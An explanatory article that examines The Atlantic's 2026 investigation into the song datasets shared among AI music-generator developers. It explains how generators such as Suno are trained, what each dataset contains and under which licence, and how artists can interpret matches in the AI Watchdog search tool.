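# Which songs AI music generators are trained on: The Atlantic's 2026 investigation and how to check the evidence

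## What The Atlantic found and how music generators learn

An AI music generator turns a written request into finished audio, usually with singing and instruments. It learns to do this from a training dataset, a large collection of existing recordings and descriptions of them. The companies that sell generators seldom disclose what their datasets contain. On 14 June 2026, the American magazine The Atlantic published *The Millions of Songs Mashed Into AI-Generated Music*, an investigation by its staff writer Alex Reisner into the music available to AI developers. Reisner found four datasets that developers share with one another, which together list about 21 million tracks. The magazine made the datasets searchable by artist.

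Reisner's article is dated 14 June. Some accounts say 15 June, probably because Engadget's *Investigation by The Atlantic reveals many millions of songs*, a news story from that day, described the databases as published "today".

The two largest datasets are LAION-DISCO-12M, with about 12 million tracks, and Sleeping-DISCO-9M, with about 9 million. The other two have just over 100,000 tracks each. The Irish music site Nialler9 explains that one of these comes from the Free Music Archive, a website where artists share their songs. Some songs are in more than one dataset, so the number of different songs must be lower than the total of 21 million.

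Reisner found the datasets by reading developers' research papers and searching the sites where they exchange data. This method can find collections that someone has described or shared publicly, but it will miss any that a company assembled and kept private. A company facing lawsuits over its training data has good reason to do that. The Atlantic presents the four datasets as examples of the many sources available to developers.

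### What the article leaves open

Reisner could name users of only one of the four datasets, the Free Music Archive dataset. Google has written about training models on it, and Stability AI, a company best known for its image generator, has used some of its songs. The Atlantic writes that "we don't currently know who has used the others." The Free Music Archive dataset holds roughly half of one per cent of the 21 million tracks, and the article doesn't link any company to the rest.

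People have downloaded the datasets thousands of times, but the download counts don't identify them, and many may never have built a music generator. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Four music datasets holding millions of tracks are being shared*, academic researchers published the Free Music Archive dataset in 2017 to help others study how software searches and sorts music, and LAION, the German non-profit behind the largest dataset, released it for research and warns against commercial use. Companies could still use the data, but because these datasets were released for research, a download is weak evidence of a commercial product.

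The Atlantic also compares the datasets with those behind commercial generators and finds them similar in size, noting that Google trained a model in 2022 on 44 million tracks, or 42 years of music. That averages about 30 seconds a track, so Google's "tracks" must have been mostly short excerpts. The 12-million-track dataset would take 91 years to play, or just under four minutes a track, the length of a whole song. Measured in hours, a dataset that anyone can find online is therefore about twice as large as the one Google used. A developer could plausibly build a serious generator from these lists, though their size doesn't show that anyone has.

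Much of the press coverage ran the two together. The Polish technology site Telepolis headed its story *Skąd AI kopiuje muzykę?* ("Where does AI copy music from?"), but Reisner's findings can't settle that question for any of the well-known generators. Landes wrote in Gadget Review's *Millions of Copyrighted Songs Were Fed to AI Music Generators* that there was now proof. Hypebeast's *Bad Bunny, Taylor Swift Among 21 Million Artists* counted tracks as artists. The Spanish outlet Qué! made a plainer mistake in *The Atlantic publica una base de datos de música entrenar IA* (2026), reporting that Google and Stability AI had confirmed using the database of 12 million songs. MusicRadar's *It just seems dishonest. It seems like theft* described the technology companies as scraping songs "illegally", although Reisner had written that no court had yet ruled in any of the dozen or so lawsuits over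 the practice.

Other journalists read the article more carefully. In *Norske musikere er funnet i KI-datasett*, a report on Norwegian musicians in the newspaper Klassekampen, Larsen and Kifle (2026) wrote in their opening that developers may have used the songs, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

### The ice dancers' song

Reisner opens with an AI-made song in which a listener could hear an older one. Katerina Mrazkova and Daniel Mrazek, Czech siblings who compete in ice dance, needed music for a routine with a 1990s theme. They chose a track called "One Two", credited to "AI", and skated to it at two competitions in the autumn of 2025, the Lombardia Trophy and Skate Canada, as the music site Stereogum reported. The opening line, "Every night we smash a Mercedes-Benz", is one of several recognizable from "You Get What You Give", a 1998 hit by the American band New Radicals.

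The journalist Shana Bartels first reported the borrowing in a skating newsletter that November. By the Winter Olympics in February 2026, the pair's track had different lyrics but much the same music, according to Gizmodo's *Olympic Figure Skaters Get Heat for Using AI-Generated Music* (2026).

Only the lyrics pointed to the New Radicals song. The Atlantic describes the rest of the track as arena rock in the style of Bon Jovi, and The Daily Dot's *Deduct points for this* noted that the skaters' official biographies also presented it as a tune in that band's style. None of these reports names the generator. Reisner concludes that the model that made the track had "likely" learned from the New Radicals song. This is a sensible guess, but its strength depends on how a generator uses its training data to make a new song.

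### How a generator learns

The two most prominent services are Suno and Udio. According to the law professor Matthew Sag's *Competition from AI music, Country Girls Make Do* (2025), a user types a request and gets back a complete song with lyrics, vocals and cover artwork. Suno, an American company, released its first test version in July 2023 and had passed 10 million users by May 2024.

Neither company publishes its full design, but a fair amount about Suno's has come out in court. GEMA, the German society that manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued Suno in Munich, and the regional court there, LG München I (2026), described how the system works in its judgment of 31 July. *How AI Music Works* (2026), by the musician and researcher Joshua Stewart in the magazine Sound on Sound, clearly explains the general technique.

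For training, Suno gathered millions of recordings and collected details about each one, such as its title, genre and lyrics, from openly accessible web pages. It then joined the audio and the details into what the court calls bundles. This pairing later allows a written request to steer the sound, because a model that has processed thousands of recordings labelled "disco" learns what they have in common. Suno needed whole recordings because a model can't learn from a fragment how a song develops over several minutes.

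The next step is compression. At CD quality, one second of a single audio channel is 44,100 numbers, so a three-minute song is nearly eight million, far too many to process efficiently. An encoder therefore cuts the sound into slices and replaces each slice with audio tokens, numbers that stand for very short pieces of sound. Each slice is between about 10 and 50 milliseconds long, according to LG München I, so a three-minute song becomes roughly 3,600 to 18,000 slices.

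EnCodec, an encoder from the technology company Meta, is one that Stewart explains in some detail. It relies on several codebooks, which are lookup tables of sound fragments. Let x be the encoder's numerical description of a slice. The first codebook supplies the entry closest to x; call it c₁. This leaves an error, x − c₁, and the second codebook supplies the entry closest to that error, and so on down the line. With K codebooks the result is

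x ≈ c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K

and the tokens are simply the positions of those entries in their tables. Each codebook adds finer detail. Some detail is lost for good, and the designers accept this as the price of a smaller file. A decoder can later turn the tokens back into sound.

Once music is a string of tokens, a developer can use a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The transformer takes the tokens so far, along with the description, and computes a score z for every token that might come next. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

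pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

During training the right answer is always available, because it is the token that comes next in the recording. The usual penalty for a prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the right token. The penalty is 4.6 if that probability was 1 per cent and 0.69 if it was 50 per cent. After each batch of predictions, the training software shifts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. The parameters start out random, and Suno adjusted its model's over many cycles and billions of calculations.

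To build a diffusion model, developers add artificial noise to audio and train a network to estimate how much of the result is noise. To generate music, the system starts with pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the system subtracts part of the estimate, and the process repeats until little noise remains. The written request guides each round. LG München I found that Suno's system contains both a transformer and a diffusion model. Stewart suggests that the transformer may generate the song while the diffusion model improves the sound quality.

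Training produces a very large set of parameters. It contains no audio files, so nobody can find out whether a song was used by looking for it in the model, and even the developer would have to check the training records. In some cases the model can still reproduce a song it learned from, which researchers call memorisation. The transformer always computes the same probabilities for the same input, but the system may then choose at random among the likely tokens, so one request can produce many different songs (Suno returns two each time).

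### Recording and composition

A song consists of two pieces of property, the recording (the captured performance) and the composition (the melody, harmony and words). They often have different owners, typically a record label for the recording and the songwriters and their publisher for the composition, and the industry licenses them separately. Universal Music Group's October 2025 settlement with Udio, for example, included one licence for recorded music and another for publishing, according to Music Business Worldwide. The Munich case concerned only compositions, including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool".

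Each dataset entry that someone tracing a song finds points to a particular recording, but a model can learn the composition from any recording of it, including a cover, a concert video or a karaoke version. A generated track with a new singer and arrangement can also copy a composition without containing any of the original recording. "One Two" seems to be an example. The words are part of the New Radicals' composition, but nobody has reported hearing the band's recording in the track.

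### Four claims and the evidence for each

When musicians say an AI company "used" their song, they may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

| Claim | What would establish it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset lists the song | The entry itself | Whether anyone fetched the audio |
| A developer downloaded the audio | The developer's files, logs or code, or an admission | Whether the audio went into training |
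| A developer trained a particular model on the song | Training records, an admission or a court's finding; statistical tests can add support | Whether the model can produce any of it |
| The model reproduces the song | A close match between output and original, together with the request that produced it | Which recording the model learned from |

A claim in the table can be true even if the one above it is false. A song in none of Reisner's four datasets may still have been used to train Suno's models. The company told an American court in 2024 that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, tens of millions of recordings, according to 404 Media's *AI Music Generator Suno Admits It Was Trained on Essentially All Music*. A song in all four datasets may not have been used to train any model, because the link was dead or a filter removed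 the file.

The Atlantic found the New Radicals song "You Get What You Give" in two of the four datasets. That listing is certain, but the evidence for anything beyond it is weaker.

Downloading is harder to show. Three of the four datasets are link datasets, which hold web addresses and details of songs but no audio. The fourth, from the Free Music Archive, includes audio files, but only of songs that artists chose to share there, so it is unlikely to contain a chart hit. Both entries are therefore almost certainly links, and a developer who wanted the audio had to download it from YouTube or Spotify. At least one developer almost certainly has. There is direct evidence that Suno took audio from streaming services. 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* drew on leaked company data in July 2026. LG München I also found that Suno had copied the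 songs in GEMA's case, which did not include the New Radicals song, from YouTube by stream ripping, which means saving a permanent file from a service meant only to play the music.

Whether the song was in the training data depends on which generator made "One Two". If it was Suno, the company's statement to the court makes it very likely, since "essentially all" would cover a famous single that has long been on YouTube. That statement isn't evidence of what other generators were trained on.

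Hearing the lines in a track doesn't establish that the music model reproduced them, because the words may have come from somewhere else. Suno lets users type in their own lyrics, so someone could have pasted the lines in or half-remembered them. A separate language model could also have written the words, having learned them from lyrics websites without processing any music. The Olympic version kept the music and changed the words, which fits either explanation because it suggests that somebody could change the lyrics separately. The request that produced the track would probably show where the words came from, but the press reports don't give it.

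A matching tune would be better evidence. In the Munich case, GEMA's staff gave Suno the original lyrics, a title and a style, but no instructions about melody or harmony. Finding the lyrics in the output therefore proved nothing, and GEMA had to rely on the music. A matching tune could also come from the user, though, because Suno lets users upload a sample recording for it to work from.

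## What the four datasets contain

A song's listing means different things in different datasets. An entry in the Free Music Archive dataset includes the song itself. An entry in LAION-DISCO-12M links to a particular YouTube upload, while one in Sleeping-DISCO-9M combines information from a lyrics website with an automated guess at the matching video. The table also includes DISCO-10M, an earlier list that LAION set out to improve on, though it isn't one of the four datasets Reisner found.

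| Dataset | Published | Entries | Artists | What an entry holds | Terms for using the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free Music Archive | 2017 | 106,574 | 16,341 | An MP3 of the song and its details | Each artist's own Creative Commons licence |
| DISCO-10M | 2023 | 15,296,232 | 400,047 | Spotify and YouTube links, with measurements of the sound | Commercial use allowed with credit (CC BY 4.0) |
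| LAION-DISCO-12M | 2024 | 12,648,485 | 250,516 | A YouTube link and the names of song, artist and album | Commercial use allowed, though LAION advises against it (Apache 2.0) |
| Sleeping-DISCO-9M | 2025 | 8,768,103 | 648,118 | Details from the site Genius and, for most songs, a YouTube link | No commercial use and no altered versions (CC BY-NC-ND 4.0) |
| Fourth dataset | Unknown | More than 100,000 | Unknown | Links | Unknown |

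### The Free Music Archive and its licences

WFMU, a New Jersey radio station, started the Free Music Archive in 2009 as a library of free, legal music downloads, as the music-industry newsletter STVDIO explains in *How did 3 datasets quietly scrape millions of songs for AI training?* Academics made the dataset in 2017 by copying the library's music for research on music search, although the newsletter credits the station with making it.

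They could hand out the audio because the artists had chosen licences that allowed it. Creative Commons licences are ready-made licences that copyright owners use to give everyone permission in advance to use a work in certain ways. The standard ones all let people copy and share the work if they credit the artist, a condition marked BY. An artist can add NC, which rules out commercial use, or ND ("no derivatives"), which rules out sharing altered versions.

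According to The Atlantic, people can listen to the archive's songs for free but have to pay to use them commercially. This is roughly right for songs with an NC condition, since a company would need the artist's permission and the artist could charge for it. But it's too strict for songs under plain CC BY, which a company may use for free if it gives credit. The description also omits that the licences allow downloading and sharing. Without that permission, nobody could have lawfully published a dataset of MP3s. Artists have to look up the licence on each song to know what they agreed to.

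Even then, the licence may not settle whether a developer can train a generator on the song. Music Business Worldwide points out that the artists' licences were in place long before the generators. The hardest case is probably ND (no derivatives). *The Internet Archive Music Dataset* (Stamatiadis, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) describes a collection of 548,000 audio files that users of the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, had labelled as Creative Commons. The researchers left out anything under the CC BY-NC-ND licence because training a generative model "could" count as modifying the music. They did this as a precaution, and a court might disagree with that reading.

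A Creative Commons label can also be wrong, because the uploader usually declares the licence. Someone might upload a song they don't own, or record a cover, which gives them the right to license the new recording but not the composition. Stamatiadis and colleagues therefore compared their files with MusicBrainz, an open music database, and flagged any that seemed to match a composition with an ISWC, the international code for registered works. *Stable Audio Open* (2024) reports a similar check of the archive's songs that Stability AI used, in which researchers searched a large database of copyrighted music and had people review the possible matches.

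The paper describes the aim as ensuring that "no copyrighted content" was present. That wording is misleading, because most Creative Commons music is under copyright, and artists can set conditions only because they own the rights. The researchers were looking for music that the uploader had no right to license. A songwriter could therefore find their work in this dataset without having uploaded it to the site.

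### DISCO-10M, the forerunner

The larger lists were compiled without artists' permission. Luca Lanzendörfer and three colleagues published DISCO-10M in 2023 to give researchers a collection large enough for modern models. Despite its name, it has 15.3 million entries, each pairing a song on Spotify with a video on YouTube.

To make the pairs, the team had to search YouTube for each Spotify song and judge whether the result was the same recording. The list of data fields in ATYUN's *DISCO-10M*, a copy of the dataset's description, shows what they compared. They recorded how similar the two durations were, how closely the search words resembled the video's title and description, and how alike the two recordings sounded. For the last of these they used CLAP, a model that converts audio into an embedding, a list of numbers that serves as a summary. Recordings that sound alike should get similar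 embeddings. The usual way to compare two embeddings, a and b, is

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which equals 1 when they point in exactly the same direction and is close to 0 when they have little in common. DISCO-10M includes the embeddings, so it does hold some information about how each song sounds, but nobody can play them.

According to LAION (2024), DISCO-10M has "a significant number of wrong matches." LAION had a reason to find fault because it was announcing a replacement, but errors are hard to avoid when software pairs millions of songs across two services.

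DISCO-10M's makers acknowledged that some artists would object. They said an artist could either ask the team to remove the links or break a link by taking the song off YouTube or Spotify. An artist who took a song down would lose listeners, and neither option would affect audio that someone had already downloaded.

It's unclear whether anyone still distributes DISCO-10M. The team planned to host it on Hugging Face, the main website where AI developers share models and data, but a user wrote on the site's forum that he couldn't find it there. Copies downloaded earlier may still exist. DISCO-10M isn't one of the four datasets The Atlantic made searchable, so a song could be in it without appearing in the magazine's results.

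### LAION-DISCO-12M

LAION avoided the matching problem by working only in YouTube Music, which provides both the name of a song and the link to it. It began with a list of "seed" artists from different countries' charts and from genre playlists. For each artist, its software looked up others that the service treats as related, added any new names to the list, and then did the same for them. This process, which LAION calls a recursive search, found 250,516 artists. The dataset gives the name, artist, album and link for each of their songs.

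The dataset includes so many little-known musicians because an artist only had to be linked, through a chain of related artists, to somebody in a chart or playlist. Once the search reached an artist, it seems to have collected much of their catalogue. The dataset averages 50 songs per artist, compared with about 14 in Sleeping-DISCO-9M and between six and seven in the Free Music Archive dataset. Hainbach, a musician based in Berlin, has 151 songs in LAION's list, according to CDM's *Music in training sets is the new Spotify Wrapped* (2026).

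LAION also presents its longer list of seeds as a solution to the "limited number of artists" in DISCO-10M, but according to the published figures, DISCO-10M has about 400,000 artists, well above LAION's own total. The two teams may have counted artists differently.

LAION puts the number of songs at 12,648,485, but the description in The Atlantic's search tool, which CDM quotes, gives 12,320,916, a difference of 327,569 entries, or 2.6 per cent. The magazine may have removed duplicates or dead links, though neither source explains the gap. If the tool searches only the smaller set, some songs in LAION's original list won't show up.

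LAION lists several research uses for the dataset, including recommendation systems and a search engine that finds songs similar to a clip. It also mentions "generation" among the tasks researchers might study, so it anticipated at least research on music generators. It "strongly" advises against industrial use, and even more strongly against building finished products with the data in its original form.

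This is only advice, however. LAION's licence, Apache 2.0, is common for software and permits commercial use. CDM argues that any AI product using "these databases" breaks a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use, but that licence covers only Sleeping-DISCO-9M. A company that built a product with LAION's list would be ignoring LAION's wishes without breaking its licence. It would still have no permission to use the music, because LAION owns none of the songs and can license only the list.

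According to the tool's description, LAION has received funding from Hugging Face and from Emad Mostaque, the co-founder and former chief executive of Stability AI. This funding isn't evidence that Stability AI trained any model on the list.

### Sleeping-DISCO-9M

In *Sleeping-DISCO 9M*, Ahmed, Radonjic and Rabby (2025) were open about wanting to supply data to people building music generators. They thought that the existing lists held too little information about each song and didn't reflect the popular music people listen to. Ahmed, who led the project, belongs to Sleeping AI, a research group whose members call themselves "hackers who provide datasets, architecture and theories."

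Ahmed and colleagues also write that most serious papers on large music generators overlook DISCO-10M and LAION-DISCO-12M, and that the generators' developers use music they have scraped themselves or hold privately. The team was promoting a rival dataset, so they may be exaggerating. The claim still matters for anyone who has found a song in LAION's list. If it is broadly true, the largest of the four datasets may have contributed less to generators than its size suggests, and most of the training music is in collections that no outsider can search.

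The team started with Genius, a website where people read and annotate lyrics. They wrote a program to map the entire site and save the information on every song page, using a tool that gets past Cloudflare, a service that websites use to block bots. The dataset covers songs in 169 languages and includes details such as album, year and genre. These details make it more useful to a developer than a list of links, because training a generator requires descriptions as well as audio.

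Genius pages don't include audio, so the team then had to find each song on YouTube. They searched for the artist and title followed by "Official video" and used text embeddings to pick the video with the closest title. They also compared the video's title and description to check that it was relevant.

The paper gives four example matches, and two look wrong. A search for "Messing With My Head" by Ashwin Mentoor led to the same singer's cover of a different song, "Ghost Of Me", with a similarity score of 0.78, the highest of the four. The lowest score, 0.51, went to an entry reading "O2xGen Jjsnn", which the software paired, apparently by mistake, with "Oxygen" by the band JJ72. The two matches that look right scored 0.75 and 0.77, so no minimum score would have kept them and excluded both errors. Four examples are far too few to estimate how often the links are wrong, but they show that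 a developer could follow the entry for one song and download another.

STVDIO says that the dataset includes lyrics so that models can learn from them, but the public version has only embeddings of the lyrics, which record some of their meaning but not the words themselves. Ahmed and colleagues withheld the lyrics and the Genius annotations because, they said, Genius holds the exclusive rights. They offered to share both with academic researchers after checking the intended use. The claim about rights is doubtful for the lyrics, since songwriters and publishers normally own them.

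The paper is also inconsistent about whether Sleeping-DISCO-9M includes audio. Its comparison table has "yes" under audio, but the ethics section calls it "entirely a metadata and hyperlink dataset." The second description fits how the team built it.

Sleeping AI took the dataset down after The Atlantic's investigation, and the team withdrew the paper, according to OkayAfrica's *Here's Everything Going On in AI and Music Right Now* (July 2026). In a statement, the group blamed public controversy and doxing (the publication of people's private details), which it said had put the authors' safety at risk. It denied that the dataset had "hosted, indexed, or distributed" copyrighted media, and said nobody had ever trained a generative model on it.

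Sleeping AI's denial about hosting is consistent with the paper, but its denial about indexing is harder to accept, because the paper presents the YouTube links as one of the dataset's contributions. Sleeping AI can speak for its own training work, but it can't know what everyone who downloaded the list did with it, and the removal doesn't affect their copies.

### The dataset without a name

The other small dataset must be a list of links, since only the Free Music Archive dataset, of the four, contains audio. That list probably includes the Spotify links that The Atlantic mentions, because LAION-DISCO-12M and Sleeping-DISCO-9M both link to YouTube.

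STVDIO similarly describes it as 100,000 Spotify and YouTube links to popular songs. The newsletter calls it the "Private Pointer" and says that unknown people made it and passed it around developer forums as a "black-market" document for building unlicensed generators. It gives no source for any of this, and its account of how the file circulated is hard to reconcile with other reports. Reisner found the datasets through research papers and data-sharing sites, and Music Business Worldwide says that people have downloaded each of the four several thousand times, a count that would be unlikely to exist for a file that circulated only in private.

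The dataset's identity is therefore unconfirmed. Its size doesn't help much in identifying it, because other research collections are about as big. Until someone identifies it, a listing there shows that a song was on somebody's list of links, but there are no known makers to ask how they chose the songs or whether they will remove one.

### What audits of audio datasets have found

Researchers who audited nine representative audio datasets found significant amounts of copyrighted work in them, as well as bias against women and stereotypes about marginalized communities. They also found that audio datasets often come with little documentation, so they adapted the datasheet for audio. A datasheet is a standard form on which the makers of a dataset state where the data came from and what it is for.

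The big link lists contain copyrighted music because of how the songs were chosen, not because a filter missed it. A list built from the charts, or meant to cover popular songs, will consist mostly of commercial recordings. LAION says its researchers rely on overall statistics and automatic filtering and don't inspect individual items, so nobody there would have checked whether a particular artist objected.

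Even specialists can be mistaken about what these lists contain. Stamatiadis and colleagues say that DISCO-10M and its variants don't provide links to audio, but the first field ATYUN reproduces is the address of a YouTube video.

Datasets made of links have a more serious weakness, according to the same researchers, because the links break and the material behind them changes. Two developers who start from the same list a year apart will end up with different audio. So even if a company admitted to using LAION-DISCO-12M, that wouldn't prove it had obtained any particular song.

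### Counting to 21 million

The total of 21 million comes from adding up the entries. With the search tool's figure for LAION-DISCO-12M and the paper's figure for Sleeping-DISCO-9M, the sum is

12,320,916 + 8,768,103 + 106,574 = 21,195,593

and the fourth dataset brings it to about 21.3 million. OkayAfrica puts the total at roughly 21.2 million but gives Sleeping-DISCO-9M "just over 9.7 million" tracks, which would push the sum past 22 million. It may have meant 8.7 million.

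The number of different songs is smaller. If A and B are the songs in the two large lists, the number of distinct songs is

|A ∪ B| = |A| + |B| − |A ∩ B|

where the last term counts the songs that appear in both. The published figures don't include that overlap. If half of Sleeping-DISCO-9M were also in LAION's list, the two together would have about 16.7 million different songs, and if all of it were, they would have 12.3 million. A large overlap seems likely among hits, since one list aims at popular music and the other grew out of charts and playlists.

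Songs also repeat within individual lists. Mixmag's *Artists can now check whether their music has been used* quotes a warning that "some datasets contain multiple copies of certain works," so the true total could be below 12.3 million. The total also depends on what counts as a song. A studio version, a live version and a cover are three recordings of one composition, so a songwriter and a record label could get different totals from the same entries.

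The playing time is easier to establish, at least for LAION's list. The Atlantic reports a total of 91 years, which averages 3.9 minutes a track, about the length of a whole song. Ahmed and colleagues give a lower figure for the same dataset, 632,424.25 hours, which is exactly three minutes for each entry in LAION's own count. Their figure for DISCO-10M also works out to exactly three minutes per entry, so they evidently multiplied the number of entries by an assumed length of three minutes.

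The Atlantic's figure for LAION's list works out at almost 800,000 hours of music. Stamatiadis and colleagues collected about 34,800 hours of music with Creative Commons labels, which they believe is the largest public dataset that pairs music with written descriptions. LAION's list leads to roughly 23 times as much, which helps explain why a developer might prefer it to music that artists have agreed to share.

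## Looking up an artist and reading the result

The Atlantic calls its search tool AI Watchdog. The magazine began the project in September 2025, according to Mixmag. It covered books, research papers and video at first, according to Electronic Groove's *The Atlantic expands AI Watchdog with music dataset search tool*. The magazine added music datasets in June 2026. In Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026), Reisner says he wanted to give people access to "some of the raw data" because it's hard to discuss the technology without knowing how companies train it.

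### Running a search and keeping a record

The tool is free and requires no account. Nialler9's *Almost every Irish and international artist you listen to* says the tool accepts an artist, a song title or an album. The Atlantic's article invites readers to search for an artist, so that is the best place to start. The tool also covers authors, YouTube creators, screenwriters and actors, according to Interspace Music's *The Atlantic Launches AI Watchdog Tool to Check Songs in Training Data* (2026). Musicians with a YouTube channel can also search for the channel, since the video datasets may include concerts or music videos that the song lists lack.

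A search returns a list of songs with the dataset each one is in and, if Reisner knows it, the date the data was collected. The tool also describes each dataset. Homegrown's *The Atlantic's AI Watchdog Database Is A Wakeup Call For Indian Creators* found South Asian musicians in "Sleeping Disco", which it describes as 9,713,413 tracks from YouTube with lyrics from Genius. That is 945,310 more than the dataset's makers reported in their paper, so OkayAfrica's figure of 9.7 million probably wasn't a slip for 8.7 million. With the larger number, the four datasets would have about 22.2 million entries in total.

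Anyone who finds a match should write down the dataset, the artist and title exactly as they appear, and the date of the search. Nialler9 also recommends taking a screenshot. This matters because datasets can disappear, as Sleeping-DISCO-9M did. OkayAfrica could still search a copy of it through The Atlantic's tool in July, but The Atlantic could change or remove that copy too.

The track identifier is the most useful detail to keep. On YouTube, it is the string of characters at the end of a video's address, unique to each upload. In 2025, Reisner investigated video datasets that lacked the creators' names by extracting these identifiers and looking them up on YouTube, as Tubefilter's *AI is trained on YouTube videos* (2025) describes. A musician can use the identifier to check whether an entry leads to the official recording or to a fan's film of a concert. If a company's download records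 ever come out in court, the identifier could also match an entry in them exactly, whereas dozens of songs may share a title. If the search result doesn't show the identifier, a musician can find it in LAION's own list, which includes a YouTube link for every song.

### Hainbach, sophia_hjkl and Björk

Musicians began posting their results within days. *AI Training Data 2026* (Schmahl, 2026), an article for the music-technology site Gearnews, mentions two from electronic music. Hainbach has 151 songs in LAION-DISCO-12M, and the breakcore producer sophia_hjkl has 138 across two datasets.

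Hainbach's result shows only that LAION's list includes his songs, not that anyone followed the links and downloaded the audio. Suno's models were probably trained on some of his music, given the company's court statement about its training data, but that would be just as likely if his search had found nothing. The search also can't show whether a generator reproduces his music, because the tool doesn't examine generated tracks.

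For sophia_hjkl, the number of different songs is less certain. If the tool counts a song once for each dataset it is in, her 138 results could be as few as 69 songs, each in both lists. She can check this herself. She said the results covered almost her entire catalogue, which Schmahl dates to between 2017 and 2024. The Free Music Archive dataset came out in 2017, so it can hold little or none of her music, and her matches must be almost entirely links. In *The Atlantic's searchable Suno and Udio training-data database*, Sophiaaaahjkl (2026) wrote that the two companies "used" all 138 songs, but her result is evidence only that the songs are listed.

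Interspace Music's *21 Million Copyrighted Songs Found in AI Training Datasets* reports 411 songs by Björk in the datasets but doesn't give a count for each one. Her ten studio albums from 1993 to 2022 contain only about 115 songs, so most of the 411 entries must be something else, such as remixes, live recordings and repeats. If any are in the Free Music Archive dataset, their audio is included, and Google or Stability AI might have used it. The total doesn't show whether any are in that dataset, whether a model was trained on them, or whether a model can reproduce them.

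The counts are also a poor guide to how much an artist's music might have shaped a generator. Interspace Music looked up the five artists with the most monthly listeners on Spotify on 26 June. Bruno Mars, who had the most listeners, had the fewest songs in the datasets, at 174. Michael Jackson, who ranked fifth, had 622. A long career with many reissues will produce a high count even if no developer ever opened the datasets.

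### How a match can mislead

Double counting is probably the most common error. To find out how many of their compositions the datasets list, a songwriter first has to group the repeated entries, live versions and remixes of each one.

Artists can also share a name. A British band called Nirvana was making records in the 1960s, two decades before the American one, so when you search for "Nirvana", you can't tell from the name alone which band made a given track. You can usually find out from the album title or the YouTube link.

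A cover may appear under the performer's name, so the songwriter won't find it by searching for their own name. Producers have the same problem, because much of their work comes out under other people's names. Searching by song title may find some of these recordings, but it will also return unrelated songs with the same title.

Entries in Sleeping-DISCO-9M need extra care because the YouTube link may lead to the wrong song. The American singer SZA found 238 songs and was certain that some were unreleased. That might be because the entries come from Genius, where users sometimes create pages for leaked songs. Fans also upload leaks to YouTube, so an unreleased song could be in the dataset without anyone having broken into a studio's files. Its entry might consist of a title and a link to the wrong video.

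### What an empty result means

Schmahl warns that finding nothing shouldn't reassure artists, since the tool can search only publicly shared datasets. One reader commented under Schmahl's article that his band, Ivor Axeglovitch, hadn't turned up, but that doesn't show whether any generator was trained on the band's music.

A song can also be missing because it is too new. LAION published its list in 2024 and Sleeping AI published its own in 2025, so neither can include a song that came out in 2026.

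How far a result should change anyone's mind depends on how much more often the lists include songs that a developer used than songs it didn't use. In terms of odds,

odds after the search = odds before × P(listed | used) / P(listed | not used)

Suppose a little-known song has an even chance of being in a company's training dataset, and the lists include 30 per cent of such songs if the company used them and 20 per cent if it didn't. These percentages are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. A match would multiply the odds by 1.5, raising the probability from 50 to 60 per cent. An empty result would multiply them by 0.7/0.8, or 0.875, lowering it to 47 per cent. For a famous song, a match would be even weaker evidence, because the lists would probably include it whether or not the company had used it.

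The Atlantic also warns beside the search box that a listing is "not definitive proof" of use because companies may leave out some works, as Simpson quotes it in *Is your track in the datasets*. The note adds that a song's absence doesn't prove it wasn't used, because companies often combine several datasets. The first reason is too weak because it assumes that a company used the dataset and may only have skipped a particular song. Nobody has shown that a company used three of the four datasets.

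### What the press got wrong

Many reports lost this distinction, often in the headline. Schmahl is careful about empty results and admits that the tool can't cover companies with secret collections, but the article is headlined as revealing whose music "Ended Up in Suno and Udio". Paste's *Artists speak out against their catalogs being used to train AI* (2026) describes all 21 million tracks as training material. It also says The Atlantic found imitations of Michael Jackson and Ed Sheeran while "testing the tool", but the tool can't find imitations, and The Atlantic took those examples from the record labels' lawsuit against Suno.

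Hypebeast's headline mistakenly refers to 21 million artists, though the article's text correctly refers to tracks. The published artist counts for the three documented datasets add up to 914,975, with many artists counted more than once. The fourth dataset has little more than 100,000 tracks, so the four together can't include many more than a million artists.

| Published wording | What is wrong with it | Accurate wording |
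|---|---|---|
| Schmahl: music that "Ended Up in Suno and Udio" | Nobody has linked either company to the four datasets | Music listed in datasets that AI developers share |
| Hypebeast: "21 Million Artists" | The figure counts tracks | More than 21 million entries, including repeats, by about a million artists at most |
| Mixmag: "songs used by AI music creation platforms, including Google and Stability AI" | The evidence about these companies concerns one small dataset | Google and Stability AI have used songs from the Free Music Archive dataset |
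| Paste: tracks "being used to train AI" | Most of the tracks have no known user | Tracks that AI developers could find and download |

An accurate sentence about a single song would be, "This song is listed in LAION-DISCO-12M, a dataset available to AI developers, but it isn't known which companies used the dataset." Electronic Groove is similarly accurate when it writes that artists can check for their recordings in datasets "commonly referenced in AI research and development."

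### How musicians reacted

The best-known reaction came from SZA, who wrote on Instagram on 21 June that "music AI has trained off 238 of my songs". She told musicians who support the technology that nothing they could say would make it acceptable to her. In another post, also quoted by Paste, she said she had yet to hear "a white AI song" and argued that Black artists are the easiest to steal from because they lack legal protection. The producer Jaymie Silk, quoted by CDM, argued that AI companies need the rhythmically dense and emotionally direct music that Black musicians developed. Readers can't test either claim with the search results, because a list of one artist's songs doesn't show what share of a training dataset comes from any tradition.

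The same day, the producer Kenneth Blume, formerly known as Kenny Beats, addressed Suno directly, writing that he couldn't imagine going to work every day "knowing you are stealing from countless struggling musicians." Whether the training was theft is a legal and moral question. But Blume didn't need the tool to accuse Suno of using musicians' work without asking, because the company's own court statement is much stronger evidence of that than a listing in a dataset nobody has connected to Suno.

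Some listeners had said that the music of DJ Sabrina the Teenage DJ, an electronic act with 22 songs in the results, sounded like AI. She suggested that this was because Suno had trained on a dataset that included her music. She pointed out that nobody had made the comparison before such datasets came into use, but nobody could have made it before music generators existed. Her songs are also only about one in a million of the entries, so they are unlikely to have shaped how a model's output sounds in general, although a model might still memorise one of them.

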